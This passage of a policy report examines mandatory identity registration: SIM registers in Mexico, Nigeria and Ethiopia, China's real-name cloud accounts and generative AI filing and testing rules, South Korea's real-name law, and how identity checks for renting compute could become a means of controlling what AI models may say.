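GSMA's *The Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Card Users* (2013) found no evidence that registration reduces crime, and GSMA's *Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Cards* (2016) repeated this finding. The GSMA's members have to pay for registration, so they have an interest in this conclusion. A lack of evidence also doesn't prove that registration has no effect.

In 2012 the European Commission asked EU governments for evidence of actual or potential benefits of compulsory SIM registration. Privacy International reports that the Commission concluded from their answers that a single EU approach would help neither criminal investigations nor the common market. The Commission surveyed governments rather than studying crime, and a national register might still help local police even if a common European one would add nothing.

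The best-known evidence that registration works comes from the Philippines. Manila Bulletin's *SIM card registration works* reports that police recorded a 42.9 percent fall in cybercrime after registration took full effect. The police counted cases before and after, without a comparison group, so the fall could also reflect other police work, a change in how many victims reported crimes, or an unusually bad period beforehand.

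A better study would compare similar places that introduced registration at different times and separate crimes committed by phone from other crimes. No such study of SIM registration appears to exist. In Tanzania, which records biometric data, the Institute for Security Studies' *More questions than answers* found neither empirical evidence of less crime nor proof that registration improves law enforcement.

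### Mexico's first register

Mexico has tried compulsory registration three times. In 2008 its telecommunications regulator wanted phone companies to help locate phones criminals used for extortion and kidnapping, and said this would require a complete register of users, including prepaid customers. The register, RENAUT, began in 2009.

Opponents of Mexico's second SIM register argued that nobody had checked the information people gave for the first one, so it was easy to register under someone else's name. They also said that a breach of the database had exposed users' personal details. Their arguments appear in a Supreme Court judgment, SCJN's *Acción de inconstitucionalidad 82/2021 y acumulada* (2025). They had a reason to emphasize the failures, but Mexico repealed the first register after three years because an assessment found that it had not helped to prevent, investigate or prosecute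 the crimes it targeted, according to a GSMA report quoted in Statewatch's *UK history repeats itself with calls to introduce mandatory SIM registration*.

The assessment is weak evidence against registration in general, because a register that verified identities might have worked better. But RENAUT did show that honest customers bear the risk of a bad register. They had supplied accurate details that were worth stealing, while a criminal who gave a false name had little to fear from the breach.

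### The biometric register of 2021

In April 2021 Mexico's Congress created a second register, PANAUT, to hold much more sensitive data. Phone companies would have collected each customer's name, nationality, identification number and biometric data, and passed them to the telecommunications regulator for a central database.

A minority of senators and INAI, the national data protection authority, challenged the law in the Supreme Court. They objected that security and justice authorities could obtain the data without a judge's approval, and that the law did not specify which authorities or crimes it covered. The law also presumed that a phone's registered owner had done whatever was done with it. If a thief used a stolen phone for extortion, the owner would have had to prove that somebody else had made the calls. The challengers added that the authorities already had legal ways to obtain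 information about phone users.

The regulator, then called the IFT, did not want to run the register either. It brought its own constitutional case and won a suspension of its duty to build the database, which the Supreme Court's First Chamber confirmed by four votes to one, according to the IFT. It then left the register out of its 2022 budget request.

In April 2022 the full Supreme Court annulled the whole scheme. Its press release, SCJN (2022), explains that the register failed a proportionality test, which weighs a law's purpose against the harm to people's rights. The judges thought other measures could protect public safety just as well with less damage to privacy. Mexico City's human rights commission welcomed the decision in a statement, CDHCM (2022), and repeated its view that there was no causal link between registration and lower crime.

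This reasoning did not rule out another register. The Court had rejected this one because it did more harm than the alternatives, but it had not recognized a right to an anonymous phone.

### The rules of 2025 and 2026

By the time the government tried again, Mexico had abolished INAI and the old telecommunications regulator. On December 9, 2025, the new regulator, the CRT, published guidelines that require customers to link every mobile line to their CURP, the code that identifies each person in the national population registry.

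The new rules avoid the worst features of the 2021 law. Each phone company stores its own customers' data but may not keep biometric data, photographs or copies of identity documents, according to Infobae's *México supera los 100 millones de líneas celulares vinculadas a su titular* (2026). Ricardo Castañeda, a senior CRT official, said the authorities need a court order and an open criminal investigation to get the data (quoted in Pacheco, *Registro de líneas móviles alcanza el 85%*, 2026).

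| | 2009 register | 2021 register | 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data | A government authority | The telecommunications regulator | Each phone company |
| Data | Unverified personal details | Identity details and biometrics | Verified identity details and CURP |
| Result | Mexico repealed it after three years | The Supreme Court annulled it | Customers had linked about 104 million lines by late November 2026 |

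Vanguardia's *Líneas telefónicas que deberán registrarse a la CURP* (2026) explains that customers who register online photograph both sides of their identity document and then look into the phone's camera to prove they are present. The CRT says the system deletes the face data as soon as the session ends, but customers have no easy way to check this. El Imparcial's *Registro de celulares en México* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a court protected one user from having to give a phone company fingerprints, iris scans or a biometric CURP. The CRT says companies should not ask for any of these.

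Existing customers originally had until June 30, 2026 to register. Because so many missed that deadline, the government replaced it with ten new ones, from August 15 to December 31, based on the last digit of the phone number. Diario Imagen's *Hasta 24 millones de líneas celulares quedarían suspendidas este mismo año* (2026) reports that Castañeda said cutting off 80 million lines in a day would be almost technically impossible.

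These deadlines could provide the kind of evidence that has been missing. The last digit of a phone number has nothing to do with whether its owner is a criminal, so researchers could compare complaints about numbers ending in 0, which lost their anonymity in August, with complaints about numbers ending in 9. Criminals might switch to numbers with later deadlines, which would exaggerate the effect but at least show that they dislike registration.

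There are already signs of false entries. Some people have checked the register and found unfamiliar numbers linked to their CURP, according to Pulso's *Usuarios reportan números celulares adicionales vinculados a su CURP*. The system shows them only the last four digits of these numbers. To remove a number online, they have to photograph their identity document and pass another face check, so people whose identity has been misused must hand over more information to correct the register.

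### Who loses their phone

A suspended line in Mexico can still call emergency services, public helplines and the phone company, and receive emergency alerts. It cannot make other calls, receive text messages or use mobile data. Expansión's *El "apagón" de los SMS* (2026) points out that this also affects people who log in to other services with codes sent by text message. They may lose access to their email even when they have an internet connection.

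The CRT expects about 25 million unused lines to disappear, including promotional cards that customers never activated. But many suspended lines did have users. The deadline for numbers ending in 6 was November 15, and later that month customers had reactivated about 1.2 million of them, according to Pulso's *CRT registra 104 millones de números celulares en México* (2026). Customers who have the right documents can restore service for free at any time, which limits the harm to them.

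About a billion people worldwide cannot prove their identity, according to Digital Watch's *Access to mobile services and proof of identity 2021*, a summary of GSMA research. The research also found that women, refugees, people with disabilities, the unemployed and people with only a primary education are less likely to have a SIM card in their own name. Privacy International's *SIM card registration* also lists undocumented migrants among those who may be unable to register.

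Many of these people presumably use a line registered to a relative or friend, so police who check the register find the wrong person. GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs* also warns of an underground market in stolen and fraudulently registered cards. A strict identity check can therefore make a register less accurate, because people who fail it still need a phone.

### What an identity number makes possible

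A name is a poor way to connect two databases, since many people share one and clerks spell it differently. Suppose a tax office wants the phone numbers of a million people who owe money. If software cannot match 5 percent of the names with confidence, and an employee needs five minutes to sort out each one, the work takes about two years of one person's time:

1,000,000 × 5% × 5 minutes = 250,000 minutes ≈ 4,200 hours

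If both databases contain the same identity number, a computer can match their records in minutes. The tax office would still need legal permission, but the cost would no longer discourage it from asking. The same number could also link a phone line to a bank account, a medical file or a list of welfare recipients.

The CURP is especially informative because it contains letters from the person's name, their date of birth, their sex and a code for their state of birth. In 2025 Mexico began turning it into a biometric identity document, which the government presented partly as a way to find missing people. So even if phone companies delete every face scan, the CURP they keep can lead to another database that contains faces and fingerprints.

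For the same reason, records of cloud customers would be easier to combine with other databases under Egan and Heim's scheme, which includes government identity numbers, than under the US Commerce Department's proposal, which leaves them out.

### Nigeria ties phone lines to a national number

Nigeria began requiring SIM registration in 2011 and enforced it harshly. In 2015 its regulator fined the phone company MTN $5.2 billion for failing to disconnect about five million improperly registered lines, though it later reduced the fine to about $1.7 billion.

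In December 2020 Nigeria's government ordered phone companies to link every line to its owner's National Identification Number, and at first gave them two weeks. The country had around 200 million lines, but only about 43 million people had an identification number. The government postponed the deadline repeatedly. In April 2022 it made the companies block outgoing calls from about 73 million lines that customers had not linked.

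Officials justified the link as a way to fight kidnapping and other crimes. It also put great pressure on people to join the national identity database, which passed 100 million entries in 2023. Phone companies had originally collected identities to keep a record of their own customers. The government was now openly using the threat of losing phone service for a new purpose, which was to fill the national database.

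The link helped the police less than its supporters had hoped. In January 2024, after a series of kidnappings near the capital, Isa Pantami, the former minister who had introduced the link, defended it but suggested that crime-fighting agencies were not using it effectively. Later that year, the digital rights group Paradigm Initiative reported that a website was selling Nigerians' identity data for as little as 100 naira, a few US cents. The identity agency denied that anyone had breached its database.

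### Ethiopia and political dissent

Warnings that governments will use SIM registers against protesters are much more common than documented cases. Privacy International's *Africa* explains that a state can use registration data to infer who is probably making a call, or who was at a certain place at a certain time, but this explanation does not describe a particular government doing so.

Ethiopia in the early 2010s is one of the better-documented cases. The state owned the only phone company, and Freedom House reported that customers had to provide their name, address, government ID number and photograph to get a SIM card. The government could use the register to cancel people's cards and stop them from getting new ones.

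Human Rights Watch interviewed more than 100 people for its 2014 report *They Know Everything We Do*, including victims of abuse and former intelligence officials. It found that security officials could get phone records without a warrant, and that interrogators used call records and recordings against people they accused of belonging to banned opposition groups. The authorities had also used information from mobile phones to locate protesters.

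The interviews cannot establish how often the registration data was decisive. Interrogators could have learned a person's number from a seized phone or an informer, and the call records would have existed without a register. But the register let officials look up a number's owner, and there was no independent company to obstruct them.

### The governments' case

Mexico's government argues that anonymous phones help criminals commit fraud, extortion and "virtual kidnapping", in which a caller pretends to have abducted a relative. The victims are often ordinary people who would trade some privacy for fewer threatening calls. The government can also say that registration takes about five minutes, that the data stay with the phone companies, and that people who miss the deadline can get their lines back.

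Registration could be useful without reducing the overall crime rate, for example if a name helps the police find one kidnapper. This argument is reasonable, but a government that relies on it should be able to count the cases in which a registered name led to an arrest. So far the CRT has reported how many lines people have linked but no results on crime, according to Infobae. The last deadline is December 31, 2026, so it is still too early to conclude that the new rules have failed.

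### Which registers the courts stopped

The register that Mexico's Supreme Court annulled combined biometric data, a central database and, according to its opponents, access without a court order. Other courts have accepted more modest schemes. In *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights upheld Germany's registration of prepaid customers by six votes to one. The court considered the interference with privacy fairly limited because companies stored only basic details such as names, addresses and birth dates.

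It also mattered who brought the case and when. In 2021 a public authority and a group of senators could ask the Supreme Court to annul the entire law, and the suspension meant the regulator did not have to start building the database. The challenges to the current rules come from individual users through the *amparo*, a constitutional-rights lawsuit that normally protects only the person who brings it. La Razón's *SCJN define a jueces para atender amparos contra el registro de números* (2026) reports more than a thousand of them, while Castañeda mentions a few hundred and says that no court has suspended the rules.

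On October 5, 2026, Mexico's Supreme Court decided by six votes to three that specialist telecommunications courts in Mexico City should hear all legal challenges to mobile phone registration. María Estela Ríos González, who dissented, feared that this would deny many users prompt justice. The decision does not settle whether the rules are constitutional, according to Excélsior's *Jueces especializados en Telecomunicaciones deben atender amparos contra registro de celulares*. By the time of the ruling, customers had registered more than 86 million lines.

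## Real-name cloud accounts and algorithm filing in China

In China, people have to prove who they are to get a phone number, and again to rent a server, open a website or post a comment. A company that offers the public a chatbot has to file details of it with the government. China probably comes closer than any other country to customer identification for compute, although its officials did not design these systems to find large training runs.

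### From microblogs to cloud servers

In December 2011 Beijing's city government ordered microblog companies to verify their users' identities. Users could still post under pseudonyms, but the companies had to know their real names. A year later, China's legislature extended the duty nationwide and applied it to phone lines, internet access and services for publishing information. In 2016 it included the same duty in the Cybersecurity Law, which passed by 154 votes to none with one abstention, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2025).

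CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) translates the current text of the law. Under Article 26, companies must obtain a customer's true identity before providing internet access, domain names, phone lines, messaging or a place to publish, and must refuse anyone who will not give it. They must also keep network logs for at least six months and help the police and state security agencies investigate crimes and protect national security. The article on helping the police does not mention a court order.

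Article 26 does not mention cloud computing either. Legislators extended the identification requirement to cloud services in 2022, in a law against phone and internet fraud. China Daily's translation, *Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law of the People's Republic of China* (2022), lists cloud services and server hosting among the businesses that must turn away unidentified customers, along with online games, live-streaming and advertising. If the police suspect a phone card of involvement in fraud, the same law lets them make internet companies check every account opened with it, which could include a cloud account.

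The first amendments to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). They raised the maximum fine for failing to remove prohibited content from 500,000 yuan (about $74,000) to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) where the consequences are exceptionally severe. The maximum fine for failing to identify customers stayed at 500,000 yuan, one-twentieth as much.

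### Opening an account at Alibaba Cloud

To rent a server in mainland China from Alibaba Cloud, one of the country's largest providers, a customer first opens an account with a phone number. An individual then enters their name and national identity number and scans their face with a phone. A company enters its registered name and its unified social credit code, the number that identifies each Chinese organization. It can prove that the application is genuine with a face scan of its legal representative or by reporting the amount of a tiny payment that Alibaba sends to the company's bank account.

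Anyone who uses the server to run a website has to make another filing, which has existed in its present form since 2005. The customer gives the cloud provider the site's name and domain, and the identity and contact details of the person responsible for it. The provider checks these and passes them to the provincial telecommunications authority, which can take up to 20 working days to issue a filing number. The owner displays this number at the foot of the website. The owner must also file with the police within 30 days of the site going online. Microsoft, whose Chinese cloud service is run by a local company, warns that this company may suspend a customer's access if a filing is missing.

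Like the US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, China's real-name checks have no compute threshold. But Chinese providers also check Chinese citizens and collect their national identity numbers, so a cloud account is as easy to match with other records as a Mexican phone line.

### A number that hides the name from websites

Repeated identity checks leave copies of people's details with hundreds of companies, any of which might lose them. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, proposed a solution in July 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *China's Proposed Regulations on National Network Identity Authentication Public Services* (2024). A person proves their identity once to a government platform and receives a "net number" and a digital certificate. When they join a website, the platform confirms that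 they are a real, identified person, so the website does not need their name.

Six agencies issued the final rules on online-identity authentication, which took effect on July 15, 2025. MLex's *China's new measures for online-identity authentication to take effect July 15* (2025) describes the system as encouraged rather than compulsory. Biometric Update's *China approves cyberspace IDs as part of federated identity scheme* says websites should not ask people who use the system for additional identity details in plain text. Nationality For All, a group that works on statelessness, reports that websites also have to treat users equally however they verify their identity.

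This protects people's privacy from companies and thieves but may reduce their privacy from the government, because one official platform could show it where a person has accounts. That information was previously scattered among many companies. In a post that later disappeared, Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, compared the 2024 proposal to installing a monitor on everyone's online behavior.

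A critic quoted in Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China Introduces National Cyber ID Amid Privacy Concerns* (2025) warns that someone banned from one website could previously go to another, but officials who revoke a person's certificate "can effectively erase your entire online existence". That danger is limited while people can verify their identity in other ways, but it would grow if websites stopped offering those alternatives.

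### What AI companies have to file

Separately from the identity checks, the CAC has built a register of algorithms. Since March 2022, companies that use algorithms to recommend, rank or filter information have had to file them if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capability", which in practice means it could influence what many people think or help them organize. A January 2023 regulation extended the duty to companies that generate text, voices, images or virtual people, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a lawyers' guide to China's AI rules (解, 任 and 周, 2026).

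A company has ten working days after launching such a service to file the algorithm's type, its purpose and a security self-assessment. The public sees only a short description. Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du of the Carnegie Endowment examined the register in 2022 and found that companies also had to describe their training data to the regulator and disclose whether the algorithm used biometric or identity information.

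Another procedure, for generative AI, began in August 2023. A company that offers its own model to the public files it with the CAC. A company that uses someone else's filed model in its app completes a simpler registration with the local office. The filing covers the model's origin, training data, capabilities and content controls, according to Mondaq's guide for companies, *企业AI备案了吗？*. The registration mainly covers who operates the app and which model it uses.

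Foreign companies have gone through both procedures. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026) reports that Mercedes-Benz's Chinese subsidiary completed the procedures for a voice assistant that uses ByteDance's model, while Siemens obtained a separate filing for its own model. In each case a Chinese legal entity took responsibility, so officials can act against a company in their jurisdiction if the system produces output they object to.

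By October 31, 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered 955 applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that these are not counts of models or companies, since one company can file several services.

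Registered apps must show users the name and filing number of the model behind them, so the regulator can trace a chatbot in a car or a shopping app to the company that supplied the model. Enforcement has also become stricter. Mondaq reports that the CAC began a campaign in April 2026 that made missing filings a priority, and that officials dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products in its first phase. That total includes other violations, so it does not show how many companies had failed to file.

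### A thousand questions for a chatbot

Before filing, a company has to test its model's outputs. A February 2024 technical standard, which became the basis of a national standard in 2025, lists 31 risks. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the government and content that damages the country's image. Other risks, such as discrimination and the theft of trade secrets, would be familiar in any country.

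The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and draws 1,000 of them at random. At least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company also writes 500 questions that the model should refuse. In a sample of 300 of these, the model may answer no more than 15.

To stop companies from passing that second test by making their models refuse everything remotely political, the standard adds another 500 questions on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. The model may refuse no more than 5 percent of them, so it has to discuss politics in an acceptable way. Officials can also run their own tests. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that they were asking models from ByteDance, Alibaba and others large batches of questions, many about political subjects and President Xi Jinping.

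None of these tests measures how much computing power went into a model. A small model whose output expresses disapproved opinions would fail them, but Egan and Heim's scheme would not cover it.

### Rules for AI companions

On July 15, 2026, further rules took effect for AI that imitates a person, such as a companion chatbot. In its December 2025 draft, the CAC proposed that providers assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, remind them to take a break after two hours, and have a human take over if a user threatened suicide. Children would need a guardian's consent to use emotional companionship services, and providers would have to be able to identify users who were children but had not said so.

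These are reasonable protections, but they require information that an ordinary identity check does not supply. To notice that a user is becoming dependent, a company has to monitor how the user talks and for how long. If it also knows the user's real identity, it holds a named person's emotional history. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable customized human-like agents ahead of the rules. One of the 133 services filed in September and October was for human-like interaction, so companies have not given up on such services.

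### Whether the systems are connected

The published rules describe separate systems run by different agencies, not a single one linking every cloud customer's identity to the content of every chatbot. The telecommunications ministry oversees website filing, the police have their own filing, and the CAC handles algorithms and generative AI. The CAC's own website shows two filing numbers at the bottom, one from the ministry and one from the police, and neither relates to AI.

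Different events also trigger the duties. If a company in Hangzhou rents ten thousand chips and trains a very large model for its own engineers, the cloud provider verifies the company's identity, but the company does not have to file the model because the generative AI rules cover only services offered to the public. A tutoring company that rents no chips but adds a filed chatbot to its app has to register. The Chinese government would learn about the tutoring company and could miss the one training the large model, the opposite of what Egan and Heim wanted. No published rule appears to require cloud providers to report a training run because of its size.

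The systems overlap in several ways. Both use the same national codes for organizations, so a clerk could quickly match a cloud account to an AI filing. A regulation on AI-generated media requires providers to verify users' identities before letting them publish. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide by an agency that helps companies file, warns that the filing can affect where a foreign company hosts its product. In April 2023, however, the CAC proposed requiring everyone who uses generative AI to provide their real identity under the Cybersecurity Law, but it left this provision out of the final rules. Most users are identifiable anyway through their phone numbers, but the omission suggests that officials were not trying to attach an identity check to every rule about AI.

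A draft cybercrime law that the Ministry of Public Security published in January 2026 may end the separation. The draft, reproduced in NPC Observer's *网络犯罪防治法（征求意见稿）* (2026), would forbid anyone to knowingly supply cloud services or rented computing power to online criminals. Cloud providers would have to detect and block illegal information and unauthorized VPNs, which people use to get around China's internet controls. AI companies would have to detect users who commit crimes or mass-produce malicious code, keep records of them and report them to the police.

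Under the same draft, companies would have to recheck identities repeatedly, and more often when and where cybercrime is common. Regulators could make them use the national online ID for accounts considered risky, so a system that people now join voluntarily could be required to keep an account. Officials could also blacklist people who break the real-name rules and order companies to restrict their accounts. If the draft becomes law, the police will have a single statute covering the customer's identity, the rented server and the behavior of the AI user.

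### Real names and the punishment of speech

The best-documented case of account records leading to imprisonment for speech in China predates the real-name rules. In April 2004 Shi Tao, a journalist in Changsha, emailed a foreign website a summary of the Communist Party's instructions on covering the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square crackdown. Yahoo's Hong Kong subsidiary gave investigators login records that led them to his newspaper's office, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Yahoo had kept these records without any real-name law, and the US cloud rule would require the same kind of records for foreign customers.

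After protests against Covid restrictions in November 2022, CNN reported that police had called a protester because the protester's phone had been near the demonstration. The location data came from the phone network, but SIM registration meant police could quickly match it to a name. They could also have identified the protester through cameras or informers, so the report does not prove that they needed SIM registration.

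Identity checks also make a ban harder to escape. In October 2022, many people lost their WeChat accounts after sharing pictures of a banner on a Beijing bridge that called for Xi's removal. Some posted apologies and begged for their accounts back, because they could not start again under another name and many Chinese people use WeChat to pay for things and talk to their families.

The effect on people who have not been punished is harder to measure. Fu King-wa and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong compared microblog posts before and after the real-name policy and found in 2013 that it might have stopped some users from writing about social and political subjects. They were right to be cautious, because the government was also tightening censorship in other ways. No comparable public evidence shows how police use cloud customers' identity files, and dissidents are much more likely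 to have a WeChat account than a rented server.

### Fraud, children and what scholars make of it

The government mostly defends identity checks as a way to stop fraud. In the explanation attached to its cybercrime draft, the Ministry of Public Security describes an underground industry in which some groups supply phone cards and accounts, others attract victims, and others move the money. Prosecuting one swindler leaves the suppliers in business, so the ministry wants companies to act as a "first line of defense". This is a sensible account of organized fraud, but the same reasoning would justify identity checks for almost any service a criminal might use, and the list of services that require them has been growing accordingly.

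Protecting children is another official reason for real-name rules. Since 2021, game companies have used a national real-name system to limit minors to three hours a week, on Fridays, weekends and holidays. Zendle and colleagues (2023) analyzed billions of hours of play and found no credible evidence that an earlier, looser limit from 2019 had reduced heavy gaming. Their data did not show players' ages, so adults' play could have hidden a fall among children. The study is still one of the few independent tests of what an identity rule in China achieved.

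Scholars disagree about how political the AI filing system is. Sheehan sees controlling information as a central goal of China's AI regulations, but notes that they also cover issues such as workers' schedules and unfair pricing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, argues that regulators have been lenient because the government wants the AI industry to grow. These views are compatible, since a government can give a company freedom in its business while strictly controlling what its chatbot says about the president. The exemption for internal research and the hundreds of approvals each year fit Zhang's view, while the test questions fit Sheehan's.

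### Political control from the start

Using real names to control speech in China is mostly not function creep, if the term means a system drifting from its purpose, because the rules that required real names also restricted speech. Beijing's 2011 real-name rules listed content that microblog users could not post, including anything that damaged the nation's honor. The 2016 Cybersecurity Law contains both an identity requirement and a ban on inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. The commentator 方 lists real names and content security together among the law's basic systems in *迈入“智能时代”新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变*.

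But the system has grown in other ways, and some of them were much less obvious when it began.

| Year | Change | Kind of expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | The duty spread from Beijing's microblogs to phones and publishing services nationwide | New people |
| 2021 | Game companies used verified identities to enforce a three-hour weekly limit | New purpose |
| 2022 | Platforms began to show the public each user's province or country, based on their IP address | New recipients |
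| 2022 | The fraud law named cloud services | New purpose and people |
| 2023 | Large platforms began to display the legal names of influential accounts | New recipients |
| 2025 | A government platform began to verify identities for websites | New recipients |

The 2023 change is the closest to function creep. In 2011 users had been told that their names would stay with the company. In 2023 platforms began showing the names of people with more than 500,000 followers who posted about politics, finance and similar subjects. The platforms announced the change, but it broke the understanding on which people had given their names.

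Article 32 of China's Cybersecurity Law lets officials use information from their cybersecurity work only to safeguard cybersecurity, which the law defines narrowly as keeping networks stable and data safe. Read literally, the article bars an official from using an inspection to collect a critic's name. But the police do not need the inspector's file, because Article 30 lets them demand help from the company for national security.

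China is therefore weak evidence that a compute register with a narrow purpose would come to be used for political control. It is better evidence of how useful identity checks are to a government that wants such control, and of how easily a system designed to identify people who post comments can be extended to cloud customers.

### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea, a democracy where a court could strike down such a rule, also tried requiring real names online. From July 2007, after several suicides that people blamed on online abuse, large websites had to verify users before letting them post. The rule first applied to sites with more than 300,000 daily visitors (200,000 for news sites). In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000, which raised the number of sites covered from 37 to 153. Google disabled uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube rather than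 comply, but Koreans could still post by changing their country setting.

The benefits were small. According to the Korea Communications Commission, malicious comments made up 13.9 percent of messages in 2007, and the share fell by only 0.9 percentage points the following year. In July 2011, hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld in South Korea, a country of roughly 50 million people.

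South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the country's real-name rule for websites in August 2012. It found no evidence that illegal posts had declined meaningfully, and noted that users had moved to foreign websites. It also thought the rule discouraged lawful speech and exposed people's data to theft. It pointed out that the police could already trace an offender's IP address, and that victims could ask for posts to be removed or sue for damages. Chinese courts have no power to annul a statute.

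The ruling left other identification rules in place in South Korea. Phone customers still had to identify themselves, and the Constitutional Court upheld that requirement in 2019. A separate law made news sites verify people who commented on candidates during election campaigns, when anonymous criticism is arguably most useful. The Court upheld that law in 2015 but struck it down in January 2021.

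## Making access to compute depend on what a model may say

Chinese regulators test what chatbots say about politics, but they do not do it through the companies that rent out chips. A government could combine the two by refusing computing power to developers whose models express the wrong opinions. The argument that customer identification would help it do so has four steps:

1. Developers of large models have to rent their computing power.
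2. A government that makes cloud companies check who a customer is can also make them check whether the customer follows other rules.
3. Those rules can concern what a model says.
4. Control over compute can therefore become control over speech.

### Who has to rent chips

The first step holds for many frontier companies. Google and Meta own data centers, so a cloud company's refusal would hardly affect them. But a newcomer that wants tens of thousands of chips has few suppliers.

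The first step does not hold for small models, which can express opinions just as well. Someone who wants a chatbot that argues for a political cause can download an open-weight model and adjust it with a few thousand examples. Suppose this takes a day on eight chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second. The customer would use at most:

8 × 10^15 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 6.9 × 10^20 operations

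This is about 1/145,000 of the 10^26 operations that would have triggered a report under Biden's AI order. A government that wanted to control models' opinions would therefore have to check much smaller customers than one worried about dangerous training runs. The general identity check in the 2024 proposal would suit that government better than the AI training report, because the check has no minimum size. But the customer could still avoid the check by buying the eight chips.

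### A license number the provider can check

Officials could take the second step even though cloud companies normally do not see a customer's code or data and cannot tell what a model says. The officials could judge the model themselves and issue a license, and the cloud company would check the license number along with the customer's name. China already has something similar for websites, where a hosting company may suspend a site that lacks its filing number.

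Egan and Heim suggested that cloud providers could check compliance with safety commitments if Congress made them compulsory, and Heim and colleagues imagined providers refusing to run unlicensed models. Both proposals concern safety rather than opinions. But a provider would carry out the same check whatever the license required, including limits on what a model may say.

Verified identities would also let every cloud company recognize the owners of a developer that had lost its license, even if they applied under another company's name.

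### Disinformation in the 2024 proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal would require cloud companies to report foreign customers' models that have certain dangerous capabilities. Most of the examples it lists concern hacking, such as discovering vulnerabilities or overwhelming a website with traffic, but one concerns speech, "disinformation or misinformation generation and/or propagation".

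Misinformation usually means false information that people spread without intending to deceive, so the phrase covers honest mistakes as well as propaganda. Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by U.S. Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations* (2024) said the definition might capture text-to-image generators, because someone could use one to make a political image that spreads misinformation. It also noted that the definition was too new and broad for anyone to be certain which models it covered.

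The phrase can be read more narrowly, because the list gives examples of help with malicious cyber activity, which under Trump's 2021 order means attacks on computer systems. That definition would cover hackers who steal a ministry's emails and mix in forged ones, but it would cover a fake picture of a president only if the picture was part of an attack. The proposal would also have required only a report, and a developer could have continued training. Since almost any large language model can write a false news story, the phrase would not have singled out models with particular opinions. Still, officials had included a kind of expression in a list of dangerous capabilities, in a rule originally aimed at hackers.

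A law banning Americans from training models that can produce misinformation would probably violate the First Amendment. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to create a general exception for false statements. But the AI training report covers foreign customers, and the Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. A content rule for foreign customers would therefore face much weaker constitutional objections.

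### Amazon drops WikiLeaks and Parler

Cloud companies have already removed customers over what they published. In late November 2010, WikiLeaks began releasing about 250,000 American diplomatic cables and moved its website to Amazon's servers to survive attacks by hackers. Staff of Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, asked Amazon about the site. Amazon removed it on December 1, and Lieberman urged other companies to follow Amazon's example.

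Amazon denied that a government inquiry had caused the removal. It said WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service by publishing material it had no rights to and endangering people named in the cables. These were plausible business reasons, but the timing makes it hard to believe that the senator's interest played no part. WikiLeaks soon came back online using servers in Europe.

Amazon's removal of Parler, a social network popular with Trump's supporters, looks more like a private choice. On January 9, 2021, three days after the attack on the Capitol, Amazon told Parler that it would suspend the network's account. Amazon said that over several weeks it had sent Parler 98 examples of posts encouraging violence. Some politicians had publicly criticized Parler, but Amazon had been complaining about the network's moderation since before the attack. Parler sued for breach of contract and unfair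 competition, and a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler was offline for about five weeks before it found another host.

A company can refuse to host violent posts without breaking the First Amendment, which restricts only the government. But Amazon's removals of WikiLeaks and Parler show how much a publisher can depend on a single supplier. Neither removal required an identity check, because Amazon already knew who the customers were. Both recovered by finding another host, which would be much harder if every company had to consult the same official list.

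### When a request becomes a threat

American law limits how far officials can use private companies to silence others. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, accused Maria Vullo, New York's top financial regulator, of pressing insurers and banks to stop doing business with it after a school shooting. The NRA alleged that she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped selling insurance to gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. An official may criticize a group and try to persuade companies to drop it, but may not threaten the companies to punish or suppress the group's views.

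Courts distinguish persuasion from coercion by considering the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. WikiLeaks would have had difficulty proving coercion by these standards, because a senator cannot fine Amazon on his own and nobody has shown that his staff threatened the company.

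A Commerce Department official enforcing the 2024 proposal would have far more power. The department could inspect a cloud company's identification program, order an audit, revoke an exemption or seek heavy penalties. If that official called to ask why the company was still renting chips to a certain developer, the company would have good reason to take the question as a threat.

*Vullo* would therefore apply to a compute register, but the developer would have to find out about the call and prove that it affected the cloud company's decision. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, social media users whose posts had been removed sued federal officials for pressuring the companies. They lost because they could not show that the officials, rather than the companies' own policies, were likely to cause future removals. A developer might have the same problem if a cloud company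 said it had run out of chips.

### The order on "woke AI"

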